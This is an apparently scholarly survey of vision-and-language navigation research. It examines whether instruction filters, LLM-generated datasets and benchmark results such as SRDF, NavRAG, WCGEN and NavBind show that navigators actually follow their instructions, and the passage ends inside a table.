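SRDF's navigator reached many more goals than VER's, but in successful runs its path matched the described route no better. Some of the extra successes may have come on harder routes, or after the agent made a mistake and recovered, which would lower SRDF's average match. Even so, the 16.6-point gain in success doesn't measure how much better the agent follows directions.

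SRDF's results on the object-finding benchmark REVERIE were similarly mixed. In the test buildings, its navigator reached the right place 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the best earlier agent without prior exploration. It identified the right object 35.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for GOAT, an earlier agent. But unlike many competitors, SRDF's navigator was not pretrained on an object-finding task.

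### A higher SPL than people

The SRDF paper's abstract reports that the navigator surpassed human performance on R2R for the first time. This is true of SPL but not of success rate (SR). The last column is SPL divided by SR, the average credit per successful episode.

| R2R test | SR (%) | SPL (%) | Credit per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleVLN | 80 | 70 | 0.88 |
| People | 86 | 76 | 0.88 |
| SRDF | 85 | 78 | 0.92 |

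People reached the goal slightly more often than the navigator and stopped closer to it, 1.61 metres away on average compared with 1.82. Their SPL was lower because their routes were less direct. A person who enters the wrong room, notices the mistake and turns back still succeeds, but every extra step lowers SPL. The navigator had trained almost entirely on shortest paths, and R2R's test routes are shortest paths too. An exploration prior that favours direct routes therefore raises SPL, whether or not the agent also reads instructions better.

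### What the filter misses

The filter treats an instruction as correct if the navigator retraces the route when given it. This works only if a wrong instruction would have led the navigator somewhere else. If the navigator's learned route preferences would have taken it along the route anyway, the instruction passes regardless of its content.

In SRDF's check, the navigator may also retrace some routes from memory, because it is tested on the same routes and in the same buildings it trained on. Even the varied instructions it checks are ones it has just trained on. Pretraining used 45,000 batches of 1,024 examples, enough to show it each of the 19.5 million pairs about twice.

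The earlier fork example gives a rough idea of the consequences. An agent that always took the most common exit there got five forks right 17% of the time. Suppose that half of the generated instructions are wrong, that wrong ones pass 17% of the time, and that correct ones pass 70% of the time (all invented numbers). The share of wrong instructions among those that pass is then

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.17}{0.5\times 0.17+0.5\times 0.70}=\frac{0.085}{0.435}\approx 20\%.$$

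If wrong instructions passed the filter 40% of the time, they would make up 36% of the instructions kept. If they passed as often as correct ones, the filter would have no effect and half the instructions kept would still be wrong. That could happen in familiar buildings, since the agent in the earlier example got all five familiar forks right 77% of the time by habit.

A filter that lets some wrong instructions through still improves the dataset. In the first case, 8.5 of every 100 instructions are wrong but pass, and 56.5, both right and wrong, fail. If the loop rewrites the failures with a generator that is still wrong half the time, about 37 of the 100 instructions are wrong afterwards, down from 50. But the 8.5 wrong instructions that passed stay in the dataset permanently. They are paired with routes that the navigator can complete by habit, so they teach the next navigator that it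 can succeed without reading its instructions.

The thresholds are also looser than they look. Wang and colleagues treat an SPL of 1 as a perfect match. By the formula for SPL, however, an agent that heads directly for the goal and stops early still scores 1 if it is within 3 metres. The links in ScaleVLN's HM3D graphs average 1.41 metres, so it could stop two viewpoints short. For nDTW, a score of at least 0.9 requires

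$$DTW \le -3\ln(0.9)\,|R| \approx 0.32\,|R| \text{ metres}.$$

On a route with six viewpoints, this allows a total mismatch of 1.9 metres, so the navigator could stop one typical HM3D link too early or too late. An instruction that ends by naming the wrong piece of furniture could pass either test.

Wrong landmarks are probably the most serious problem. In the NavNuances tests, the ScaleVLN version of DUET did no better than random steps on landmark instructions. A navigator with that weakness would accept "walk past the piano" and "walk past the desk" equally often if the turns were correct. SRDF's navigator was trained on richer text and may be better at this, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing it.

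Human followers would also make an imperfect filter. In the noun-swapping test by Zhao and colleagues, people's success rate fell only from 75.1% to 51.3%. At those rates, if half the instructions in a collection had swapped nouns and the filter kept every instruction that led a person to the goal, 41% of the kept instructions would have swapped nouns.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues had already tried a different filter, a model trained to score how well an instruction matches a route, with deliberately corrupted instructions as negative examples. It scored intact instructions higher than ones with swapped nouns about 87% of the time, and higher than ones with swapped directions about 85% of the time. They used it to rank the 170,000 Speaker-Follower pairs, and agents trained on the top-ranked pairs did better than agents trained on the same number of random pairs. This filter learns to detect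 wrong words directly and doesn't depend on a navigator's behavior, but it may miss errors unlike the corruptions it was trained on.

### Independent measures of the text

Wang and colleagues can point to the generator's gains on two measures that do not involve the navigator. SPICE and SPICE-D both compare the generator's text with human-written instructions in unseen buildings. They report that SPICE rose from 23.5 to 26.2, although their detailed results start at 23.7, and the 26.2 comes from an extra round of generator training. SPICE-D rose from 28.4 to 30.9.

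The choice of filter affected the second-round generator's SPICE score. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the instructions that the first generator rated highest, it scored 23.6. It scored 23.9 with instructions chosen by CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 25.2 with those chosen by the navigator. The navigator's filter also improved the score of a weaker base model, mPLUG-Owl, from 22.7 to 24.3.

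A more direct test is less convincing. The first generator wrote instructions for 783 unseen routes, and the 400 that the navigator followed most closely averaged a SPICE score of 25.4, compared with 23.7 for all 783. However, the filter may have picked the easier routes, where any generator's text would be closer to the human version. A fairer test would rank several instructions for the same route.

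The rise in SPICE, which rewards mentioning the correct objects, also suggests that the filter is at least slightly sensitive to landmarks. However, a generator that misunderstands a route may get both the turns and the objects wrong, and a navigator that uses only the turns would still reject that instruction.

These results make it unlikely that the filter selects on habit alone, but they don't show that the instructions it keeps are correct. In the example above, filtering reduces the share of wrong instructions from 50% to 20%. That could easily improve the next generator while leaving hundreds of thousands of wrong instructions in a set of several million. SPICE cannot be used to find them. Zhao and colleagues found it useful for ranking generators by their average scores, but not for deciding which of two instructions is better. SPICE-D agrees somewhat better with human judgement. On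 150 instructions rated by one person, its correlation with the ratings was 0.590, compared with 0.543 for SPICE.

A higher SPICE score also doesn't guarantee better training data. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping*, generated instructions for the same routes with SRDF's generator and with their own, then trained identical navigators, one on each set. SRDF's generator had the higher SPICE score (26.2 vs. 20.1), but the navigator trained on its instructions had the lower success rate on R2R-CE (36.8% vs. 41.3%). The two SPICE scores come from different kinds of images, and Li and colleagues do not treat them as strictly comparable. SRDF's generator was also made for panoramas, so the continuous routes may have put it at a disadvantage.

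Li and colleagues built RSI-Nav around a shorter loop. One model writes an instruction, tries to follow it, and keeps the instruction if the attempt ends within 3 metres of the goal with a high enough SPL. The model then trains on the instructions it kept before moving on to the next 16,384 routes. Its success rate on R2R-CE rose from 52.9% to 68.6%, above the 65% that SRDF had reached in the same unseen validation buildings. RSI-Nav's filter has the same weakness as SRDF's, and it may also miss some errors because the same model writes and follows the instructions. For example, the model could mistake an ottoman for a chair both times.

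### Checking the filter with blank instructions

The filter needs a control that shows how often the navigator retraces a route without help from the instruction. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* (2026), a simulated navigation dataset, recommends a similar baseline with random or incorrect instructions. SRDF would need to run the navigator a second time on each route, with a blank instruction. If the navigator retraces the route both times, its success with the generated instruction is not evidence that the instruction is correct.

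In the invented example, the agent retraces 17 of every 100 routes by habit. Half of these (8.5) have wrong instructions and half have correct ones. Suppose wrong instructions pass the filter only when the agent retraces the route by habit, and correct ones always pass on these 17 routes. Discarding all 17 then reduces the number of pairs kept from 43.5 to 26.5 and leaves only correct instructions. It also removes about a quarter of the correct pairs, mostly for easy routes.

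Knowing how many routes the navigator can retrace with blank instructions would also help in judging SRDF's actual filter. In the last round, 0.9 million instructions passed, about 30% of the 3.07 million that the procedure calls for, one per route. More than half of those passes might not depend on the wording if the navigator could retrace 17% of the routes without text, but habit would hardly matter if it could retrace only 2%. Wang and colleagues report no run with blank or swapped instructions, so the figure is unknown.

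Blank input is unfamiliar to the navigator, so this control could make habit look weaker than it is. An instruction from a different route avoids that problem, but a navigator that uses its instructions will follow the wrong directions and may leave a route that habit would have kept it on. Running both controls would show how much the result depends on which one is used.

Neither version would catch an instruction with correct turns but a wrong landmark, because the navigator does need the turns. To catch it, the filter would have to change one landmark at a time, such as replacing "piano" with "desk", and run the navigator again. If the navigator still retraced the route, passing the filter would be no evidence that there was a piano.

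## Instructions written by large language models: NavRAG (2025)

SRDF's filter compares the navigator's path with the route an instruction describes, so it has little to check when the instruction doesn't describe a route. In *NavRAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to write 2.1 million instructions without routes. Each is a request that a resident might make to a household robot, naming a place or a need and leaving the agent to find the way. Wang and colleagues argue that such requests are a more natural way for people to talk to robots than turn-by-turn directions.

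### Two kinds of instruction

Suppose an agent starts in a bedroom and the goal is a bathroom sink. A step-by-step instruction such as "leave the bedroom, turn left, pass the stairs and enter the second door on the right" determines the route, so an agent that reads it correctly knows which way to go at every fork. A demand such as "find somewhere to wash my hands" determines only the goal. The agent has to search, and it helps to know that bathrooms are often near bedrooms. A person in an unfamiliar house would rely on the same kind of knowledge. This exploration prior lets an agent avoid reading step-by-step instructions, but with demands it is part of the skill being tested.

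A demand gives the agent much less reason to use the words at a fork. In the earlier example with three equally common exits, reading a correct direction saved 1.10 nats. Suppose the demand only raises the probability of one exit from a third to a half (invented numbers), because that hallway looks more likely to lead to a bathroom. The saving is then

$$\ln 3-(0.5\ln 2+0.5\ln 4)\approx 0.06 \text{ nats}.$$

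The saving can be larger in a training building, where an agent that remembers the sink's location needs the demand to know it should go there.

The choice of goal must still depend on the words. Suppose a house has five possible goals, all requested equally often. An agent that ignores the demand can search the whole house and pass all five, but wherever it stops, it will be right only 20% of the time. If 40% of demands are for the kitchen, always stopping there succeeds 40% of the time. An instruction intervention for this task keeps the building and starting point fixed and changes the demand:

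$$\Delta_{\text{goal}} = P(\text{stop at sink}\mid\text{wash hands}) - P(\text{stop at sink}\mid\text{watch television}).$$

The test has to record where the agent stops, because a sensible search for either goal could begin with the same moves.

### From building scans to demands

NavRAG uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives relevant text from a larger collection before it writes. The collection here is a description of the building at several levels, which Wang and colleagues call a scene description tree. They built it from the bottom up:

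1. **Views and objects.** GPT-4o-mini, a language model that also accepts images, describes six views from each viewpoint, including the objects in them and what they are for.
2. **Viewpoints.** The model combines the six descriptions into one account of the surroundings.
3. **Zones.** The model groups viewpoints into areas such as a kitchen or bedroom.
4. **The building.** The model summarizes the zones and how they connect.

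The procedure starts each zone at the viewpoint with the most connections. The language model then decides whether each neighbouring viewpoint belongs to the same area, and updates the description as the zone grows. Grouping viewpoints by distance alone could put two sides of a wall in the same zone.

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 user profiles by hand. One describes a 33-year-old lawyer who does yoga in the living room and cooks her own meals. The language model receives a profile and the building summary, then writes 50 rough instructions based on an imagined day in that person's life. For each instruction, it searches down the tree for the best zone, then the best viewpoint in that zone, then the view that contains the target. Finally, it rewrites the instruction using the descriptions it found at each step.

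One rough instruction is "Walk to the warm hall and set the wooden table for lunch". The final version adds the hall's wooden accents and the candles and napkins on the table, but also changes lunch to dinner. Although this doesn't affect a navigator, which only has to reach the right viewpoint, it shows that the rewriting step can change a request as well as add detail. The search can also introduce errors by choosing a place that doesn't meet the demand.

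The dataset has 2,115,019 instructions, averaging 29 words, in 800 HM3D buildings and the 61 R2R training buildings. Twenty profiles with 50 instructions each would give 1,000 per building, but the average is about 2,460, and NavRAG does not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues paired each instruction with the shortest paths from five random starting points, for more than 10 million routes. An agent therefore can't learn one fixed sequence of moves for each demand, but it can still learn which places the imagined users ask for most often. NavRAG does not report how evenly the demands cover the possible goals.

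### Better searching or better choices?

Wang and colleagues tested agents on 7,396 NavRAG instruction-route pairs in 11 unseen buildings. Besides SR, they reported the oracle success rate (OSR), the share of episodes in which the agent comes within 3 metres of the goal at any point. An agent can raise its OSR by searching more widely, without stopping in the right place as SR requires. The last column below divides SR by OSR to show how often agents that came within 3 metres of the goal also stopped there. MapGPT uses a language model to plan on a written map and has no navigation training.

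| Agent and training data | OSR (%) | SR (%) | SPL (%) | SR/OSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, ScaleVLN step-by-step | 31.1 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 33 |
| DUET, ScaleVLN in REVERIE style | 41.9 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 42 |
| DUET, NavRAG, 100 buildings | 46.8 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 46 |
| DUET, NavRAG, all 861 buildings | 50.0 | 30.7 | 25.4 | 61 |
| MapGPT with GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 30.9 | 15.3 | 65 |

Training on step-by-step instructions did not prepare DUET for demands. Training on ScaleVLN's REVERIE-style instructions, which describe a goal and an object, worked better, but DUET still performed far worse than the agent trained on NavRAG. Wang and colleagues report that their agent outperformed the navigators based on language models. It took much more direct routes than MapGPT, but the two had almost the same success rate.

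The comparison between 100 and 861 buildings is more informative about whether the agent reads its instructions. The larger dataset raised OSR by only 3.2 points but SR by 9.2, so the main improvement was in where the agent stopped. Learning to match demands to places would have this effect, but so would learning which places are requested most often, and only testing the agent with swapped demands could distinguish the two. The larger dataset also had more instructions, so the gain can't be credited to buildings alone.

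On REVERIE, the pattern was different. These agents were all versions of DUET, fine-tuned on REVERIE without its hand-drawn object boxes:

| Added pretraining data | OSR (%) | SR (%) | SPL (%) | SR/OSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 45.8 | 32.5 | 92 |
| ScaleVLN | 62.7 | 55.9 | 40.6 | 89 |
| NavRAG | 70.7 | 57.3 | 42.0 | 81 |

Compared with ScaleVLN, NavRAG raised OSR by 8.0 points but SR by only 1.4. The NavRAG agent passed the goal without stopping there in 13.4% of episodes, about twice as often as the ScaleVLN agent. NavRAG's advantage was therefore mainly in searching, possibly because both agents learned when to stop from the same 10,466 human-written REVERIE instructions.

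In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on REVERIE. Their agent had the highest scores among those tested without object boxes. An earlier system, VLN-Copilot, used the boxes and had about the same success rate, 57.4%, and a slightly higher SPL, 43.6%. Without fine-tuning on REVERIE, the NavRAG agent had a success rate of 36.1%, compared with 27.9% for the agent trained on ScaleVLN's step-by-step instructions. Wang and colleagues report no results on R2R or RxR, where the instructions determine the route.

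### How often are the instructions wrong?

Wang and colleagues did not measure how many NavRAG instructions are wrong, and they write that no effective method exists for checking. They judged quality by how well navigators performed. For example, MapGPT and a similar navigator succeeded more often on NavRAG than on REVERIE's human-written instructions, and Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to NavRAG's accuracy. But the two benchmarks have different goals and routes. GPT-4o-mini also described the buildings and ran these navigators, so it may have misnamed an object the same way both times.

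NavRAG's tests of its components have a related problem. In a version with 100 buildings, replacing the tree with a knowledge graph lowered success from 21.5% to 12.1%, and keeping the tree but grouping viewpoints by distance lowered it to 16.4%. Each version had its own validation instructions, so a lower score could mean that the instructions were less accurate or just harder. The test of the user profiles is fairer because both agents were tested on demands written with profiles. Training on instructions written without profiles lowered success to 18.6%.

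People can check at least a sample of instructions. For *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), three people rated each of 640 instructions on five qualities, including whether the landmarks were present and correctly placed. The average was a good 5.2 out of 6, but people had already helped verify the instructions, and an average over five qualities doesn't show how often instructions mention an object that isn't there.

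Reviewers for *AirGroundVLN* (2026), a benchmark in which a drone and a ground robot work together, checked all 14,697 candidate episodes. They accepted 43% unchanged, corrected 27% and discarded 30%. Some episodes had faulty routes, so these figures are not error rates for the text. The reviewers also required each target to be uniquely identifiable, which matters particularly for demands. A house with two bathrooms and a kitchen has at least three places to wash one's hands, but NavRAG accepts only one viewpoint as the goal. The details added in the last step may identify that viewpoint, but Wang and colleagues did not check this.

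Two papers measured errors in directions that language models write from maps. In *LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding* (2025), 49.46% of the model's responses were incorrect. Many of the errors were minor, such as a wrong reference point. In other cases, the model gave directions from a map reader's perspective instead of that of someone walking through the building. *Semantic Map-based Generation of Navigation Instructions* (2024) examined 15 instructions from each of several versions of a generator. The versions without prompting or panoramic images made errors in every example, most often by confusing left with right in the actions. Marky's errors, by contrast, were mostly about landmarks. NavRAG's demands contain few turns, so its errors are probably also about objects and places.

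In *InstruGen*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that accepts images, to write step-by-step instructions for routes taken from 3,879 house-tour videos. The model sometimes misidentified rooms, added objects that were not there or put the actions in the wrong order. To catch these errors automatically, Yan and colleagues had it list each room and action in its finished instruction, compare the list with the labels it had been given, and rewrite the instruction if the two differed.

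Yan and colleagues trained an agent on each version of the data and tested it on R2R in unseen buildings. Success was 67.4% without checks and 69.3% with the comparison. Removing stray text and language errors raised it to 70.9%, and adding a manual review gave 71.1%. They took the last result as a sign that the checked instructions were nearly as accurate as human-reviewed ones. But the agent may also have been insensitive to the errors the reviewers corrected. The automatic check can also miss errors, because the room and action labels came from other models, and an instruction that repeats a wrong label will pass.

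### Comparisons on the same routes

NavRAG does not compare its instructions with those of older generators on the same routes. The clearest such comparison is still the one Wang and colleagues ran for SRDF, whose language-model-based generator produced better training text than PREVALENT. In *NavComposer*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn lists of detected actions, scenes and objects into instructions, which they report are better than those of a conventional trained generator. They scored the text directly, without a navigator, so their scores can't show whether an agent would learn more from it.

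Yan and colleagues used GPT-4V to rewrite the human instructions for R2R's routes, then compared the two versions as training data. After pretraining on concise instructions, their agent succeeded 69.9% of the time when fine-tuned on the human instructions and 70.8% when fine-tuned on the rewritten ones. After pretraining on detailed instructions, the success rates were 64.0% and 67.3%. The test instructions were all human-written, so the rewritten text was evidently at least as useful for training. But this agent scores complete candidate routes and picks the best match, so the result may not apply to agents that choose one move at a time. All these generators describe only the given route, whereas CAST uses language models to label alternative actions.

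### Generating the views as well

*World-Consistent Data Generation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generated new views for existing R2R routes and new instructions to match. An earlier method, PanoGen, had generated panoramas from written descriptions, but a room's layout could change from one viewpoint to the next.

WCGEN prevents this in two stages. The first generates one image at each viewpoint, facing the next viewpoint on the route. It estimates the distance to every point in the previous generated image, places those points in 3D and projects them into the camera at the new position. The result has many gaps, so an image generator uses it and the real building's depth measurements as a guide to produce a complete picture. The second stage extends each picture into a full panorama. It rotates the finished parts into the next viewing direction,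 fills in what is missing and continues until the panorama joins up. The furniture and colours can change, but the basic layout stays the same.

Finally, a video-captioning model trained on the Matterport3D data writes instructions for the new views. Zhong and colleagues used the results to train DUET. The table compares it with the original DUET and with PanoGen in unseen validation buildings:

| Benchmark and measure | DUET | PanoGen | WCGEN |
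|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, SR (%) | 72.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| R2R, SPL (%) | 60.0 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| R4R, SR (%) | 46.6 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| CVDN, progress (metres) | 5.50 | 5.93 | 6.47 |
| REVERIE, correct object found (%) | 31.7 | 32.8 | 31.8 |

WCGEN's success rate on R2R was less than a point higher than PanoGen's. It hardly improved object finding on REVERIE, where Zhong and colleagues found that many of its failures involved small objects such as candles. They also report that performance kept rising as they added generated routes, but success was 74.4% with 1,000 routes, fell below that at one or more larger sizes, and reached 75.0% with 5,000, so most of the benefit came from the first thousand.

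When Zhong and colleagues paired the new views with R2R's original human-written instructions, success on R2R fell from 75.0% to 73.7% and SPL from 65.8% to 62.5%. The original instructions can misdescribe the new views. In one example, a light brown fireplace becomes yellow and a shelf of towels appears beside it. The better results with new instructions suggest that agents benefit when the text matches what they see, although the more varied wording may also have helped. WCGEN keeps the same routes, so an agent can still learn which exits those routes usually take.

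## Testing whether large navigators follow the instruction: NavBind and other tests (2026)

MARVAL, ScaleVLN, SRDF and NavRAG evaluated their datasets mainly by how often agents reached the goal. In October 2026, NavBind (Sun, Xing et al., 2026) tested more directly whether large navigators act on their instructions by giving four navigation VLAs (vision-language-action models) two different instructions at the same route fork.

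### Two endings for one instruction

Each NavBind test starts with two routes from R2R-CE or RxR-CE that share a stretch of a building and then part. At one fork, for example, one route turns left and the other continues up some stairs. Sun and colleagues build the tests in five steps:

1. Find two routes that run together up to a fork and then take different exits. The shared stretch has to be long enough for both routes to arrive facing the same way, because the meaning of "turn left" depends on which way the agent is facing.
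2. Cut both instructions at the fork. Existing annotations link each segment of an instruction to a part of the route, which makes it possible to separate the text for the completed part from the text for the rest.
3. Move the agent along the first route to the fork with the correct actions. This fixes its position and everything it has seen.
4. Give the agent the completed text with its original ending. Separately, give it the same completed text with the other route's ending.
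5. Compare the agent's next four actions under the two endings, and the probabilities it gives to the correct actions for each branch.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 with the second route's history gives another test of the same fork. Sun and colleagues kept only the tests in which the correct sequences for the two branches differ within the first four actions. This left 3,252 tests from 1,648 pairs of routes.

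The simplest score is the share of contexts in which the agent generates the same actions under both endings. The main score uses probabilities, because an agent's preferences can shift without changing its choice. Let L(A | b) be the average of −ln p over the correct actions for branch A when the agent receives the ending for branch B. The likelihood differences are then

$$d_A = L(A\mid b)-L(A\mid a),\qquad d_B = L(B\mid a)-L(B\mid b),\qquad \bar d=\tfrac{1}{2}(d_A+d_B).$$

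If d_A is positive, the agent gives A's actions a higher probability when it is given A's ending than when it is given B's. "Both+" is the share of contexts in which d_A and d_B are both positive. An agent that acts from a fixed habit scores zero on Both+, because both differences are zero.

### Results for four navigators

Sun and colleagues tested the models from *Uni-NaVid* and three newer papers: *StreamVLN* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025), *JanusVLN* (2025) and *FutureNav* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The success rates in the table are those Sun and colleagues list for unseen buildings on RxR-CE. The "ratio per action" column converts the average difference into a ratio of probabilities.

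| Navigator | RxR-CE SR (%) | Same actions under both endings (%) | Average difference | Ratio per action | Both+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1 | 85.79 | 0.0127 | 1.01 | 29.15 |
| FutureNav | 54.5 | 25.49 | 0.4411 | 1.55 | 70.60 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4 | 32.41 | 0.8360 | 2.31 | 80.38 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4 | 30.75 | 0.3643 | 1.44 | 72.88 |

StreamVLN responded most strongly, with an average difference of 0.836. The matching ending therefore made each correct action about 2.3 times as likely as the other ending did (e^0.836 ≈ 2.3). Given the losses that Sun and colleagues report for matching endings, the typical probability of each correct action was about 0.58 with the matching ending and 0.25 with the other one.

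The change at the deciding action was probably larger than this average. In 77% of contexts the two branches differ at the first action, and during scoring the agent sees the correct earlier actions before predicting each later one. After seeing a first left turn, it can often predict a second one without the instruction.

The instruction's ending hardly affected Uni-NaVid's actions. The matching ending made the correct actions only about 1% more likely, and the model generated the same actions under both endings in 86% of contexts. Its actions are also partly random, so in some of the other 14% they would probably have differed even with identical instructions.

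Sun and colleagues compare Both+ with a reference level of 25%, which assumes that d_A and d_B are each positive half the time, independently of each other. They are probably not independent. If an agent could only choose between two branches, anything that made one more likely would make the other less likely. The two differences would then always have the same sign, and random shifts would give a Both+ of 50%. An ending that makes the agent more likely to stop can have the opposite effect, because it lowers the probability of both branches and so makes one difference positive and the other negative. The chance level could therefore be above or below 25%. Three of the navigators score well above even 50%, while Uni-NaVid's score is compatible with not using the ending.

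### Does success go with following the instruction?

Sun and colleagues conclude that higher reported success does not imply that a model follows its instructions more faithfully. Their strongest evidence is Uni-NaVid, which has the highest success rate in their table, 56.1%, and by far the weakest response. But Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both list Uni-NaVid's success rate on the same benchmark as 48.7%. Sun and colleagues say their figures are the officially reported ones for the released models, so the released version of Uni-NaVid may be better than the one in the other two papers.

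If Uni-NaVid's success rate were 48.7%, it would have both the lowest success rate and the weakest response of the four navigators, and the results would no longer suggest that success rate and response are unrelated.

The other evidence is that StreamVLN and FutureNav have nearly equal success rates (54.4% and 54.5%) but Both+ scores of 80.38% and 70.60%. This comparison has a different problem, because StreamVLN generates several actions from a single view, while FutureNav generates one at a time and receives a new view after each. When Sun and colleagues score FutureNav, they move it along the correct branch between actions, so the later views show which branch it is on. This makes its later actions easier to predict without the instruction and may lower its average difference. Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN both generate several actions at once, so this problem can't explain the large gap between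 them.

Uni-NaVid's result is also hard to reconcile with either success rate. Ku and colleagues tested an agent without language on RxR, and it succeeded only 7.8% of the time. On RxR-CE, Wei and colleagues list a success rate of 13.9% for Seq2Seq, an early agent that receives instructions. An agent that never used its instructions could hardly succeed about half the time, as Uni-NaVid does, so Uni-NaVid must use them in a way that NavBind does not capture. Each action moves it 25 centimetres or turns it 30 degrees, so it travels at most one metre in four actions and may respond to the instruction's ending only after that. It may also cope badly with instructions that join text from two routes, although the other three navigators received the same instructions.

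Letting each navigator continue for longer and recording which branch it enters would help separate these explanations. Until then, Uni-NaVid's score is good evidence that the model's immediate response to instructions at forks is weak, but not that it ignores language throughout an episode.

### Which words and which routes

NavBind contains many forks where direction words are probably enough. Among the 2,498 contexts in which the branches differ at the first action, 1,504 contrast a left turn with a right turn. StreamVLN responded more strongly to these than to a choice between turning and going forward:

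| First actions of the two branches | Contexts | Same actions under both endings (%) | Ratio per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1,504 | 26.66 | 2.76 |
| Forward or right | 508 | 33.07 | 2.32 |
| Forward or left | 486 | 37.24 | 2.10 |

The weaker response when one branch goes forward could come from a tendency to go forward, like the one Yang and colleagues found in HAMT. The wording may also contribute, since "left" and "right" contradict each other more plainly than "turn left" and "walk past the table".

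Sun and colleagues do not separate out the forks where only a landmark identifies the branch. Older navigators, including HAMT and the ScaleVLN agent, responded much better to turns than to landmarks. StreamVLN's Both+ of 80% does not show that it has overcome this weakness, because the endings are complete passages that usually differ in directions, rooms and objects at once.

Many of the tests also use familiar routes. Sun and colleagues report that 2,367 of the 3,252 contexts combine two routes from the training split, and only 385 combine two from unseen buildings. StreamVLN was trained on R2R and RxR, so for most contexts its training data probably included both original instructions. It may have memorized which actions go with which text.

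To check for this, Sun and colleagues compared StreamVLN's losses on original and recombined instructions. Converted into typical probabilities for the correct actions, they are:

| Source of the routes | Original instruction | Recombined instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Training split | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Unseen buildings | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The larger drop on training routes is consistent with some memorization, as Sun and colleagues point out, but memory of the original instruction cannot explain most of StreamVLN's response. If the model had only recalled that instruction, it would have kept to the original branch when the ending changed. Instead, it gave the new branch's actions almost as high a probability as the original ones. The results in unseen buildings also support this conclusion, although Sun and colleagues do not report Both+ separately for them.

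StreamVLN also responded less when the completed part of the instruction was long. The ratio per action was about 2.4 when the completed text had at most 47 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 2.2 when it had at least 77. An agent at a fork must work out how much of the instruction it has already followed, which is probably harder with more text. But the longest texts tend to come from RxR, so differences between the two benchmarks may explain part of the decline.

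Sun and colleagues also checked where StreamVLN directed its attention in the images. Attention weights determine how much each part of an image contributes to the model's computation. When the two branches required the same first action or two, the attention maps under the two endings were fairly similar. They differed most at the first action where the branches parted. This suggests that the ending affects how the model uses its view at about the right moment. But as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a change in the map doesn't show that the model has found the relevant door or staircase, or that the highlighted region caused the action.

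The paper lists two other limits. A recombined instruction can be ambiguous or read unnaturally where the two texts meet. The four-action window also leaves out later responses and recovery from mistakes. An average R2R-CE route takes about 56 actions, so the window covers only a small part of an episode.

### Altering views, words and memory

In September 2026, Makowski, Gode and colleagues published a broader set of tests on four other navigators built on vision-language models, in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*. CorrectNav, DualVLN and AwareVLN have success rates of about 65% on R2R-CE, and NaVILA has about 54%. Makowski and colleagues concluded that these navigators are sensitive to the instruction, the current view and the stored views, and do not depend on any one alone.

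Their main measure compares a navigator's predicted movements before and after a change to its input. With x for its position after each action, φ for its heading, a tilde for the values after the change and h for the number of predicted actions, it is

$$\delta=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\left[\mathrm{MSE}(x_j,\tilde{x}_j)+\lambda\,\angle(\phi_j,\tilde{\phi}_j)\right].$$

MSE is the mean squared distance between the two positions, and λ is the weight given to a difference in heading. The score is zero if the predicted movements stay the same, and it doesn't measure which movements are correct.

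Makowski and colleagues first blurred parts of the current view at 200 decision points where people had marked the regions that mattered for the next movement. Of the 1% of pixels whose blurring had the largest effect, 66% were inside the marked regions for CorrectNav and 48% for NaVILA, with the other two navigators in between. Of the top 10% of pixels, 42% to 55% were inside the marked regions, depending on the navigator. The navigators were therefore responding to relevant parts of the view, but about as strongly to parts that people considered irrelevant. Makowski and colleagues suggest that chance associations or too little variety in the training data could explain this.

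They then removed one, three or five words at a time from the instruction and compared the most influential words with the part that people considered relevant to the next decision:

| Navigator | Most influential word was in the relevant part (%) | Top 15 words in the relevant part (%) | No deletion changed the movement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 50.93 | 37.95 | 32.41 |
| AwareVLN | 41.67 | 36.06 | 48.15 |
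| DualVLN | 40.74 | 34.05 | 20.37 |
| NaVILA | 34.26 | 29.45 | 2.78 |

Fifteen words are about half of an average R2R instruction, so the middle column roughly shows how a nearly indiscriminate choice of words would score. CorrectNav's most influential word scored clearly higher than that, but NaVILA's scored only 5 points higher. NaVILA's movements also changed the most readily of any navigator's when words were missing. It responded to the text almost every time, but often to a part that did not concern the next decision.

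An unchanged prediction is also hard to interpret. In nearly half of the AwareVLN samples, no deletion changed the predicted movement. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have inferred the missing words from the rest of the sentence, as HAMT could when it restored hidden words.

Makowski and colleagues therefore also replaced a growing share of each instruction's words with their opposites, starting from the beginning. They kept each navigator on the correct route throughout. If a navigator follows the text in order, its later decisions should change only once the replacements reach the later text. CorrectNav and DualVLN broadly showed this pattern. NaVILA's decisions changed mostly near the start of the route, which suggests that its later decisions depended more on what it saw. AwareVLN became unstable towards the end of the route at every level of replacement, and Makowski and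 colleagues could not explain why.

This part of the study bears most directly on the use of instructions, because an agent that reads an instruction in the right order must be tracking its progress through the text. However, the test measures only whether the navigator's behavior changes. If "turn left" becomes "turn right" and the navigator stops instead of turning right, it counts as sensitive to the instruction even though it has not followed it.

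The memory test shows how misleading a measurement at single decisions can be. Makowski and colleagues blurred a share of the stored images, starting with the oldest, and ran complete episodes:

| Stored images blurred | CorrectNav, SR (%) | DualVLN, SR (%) | AwareVLN, SR (%) | NaVILA, SR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
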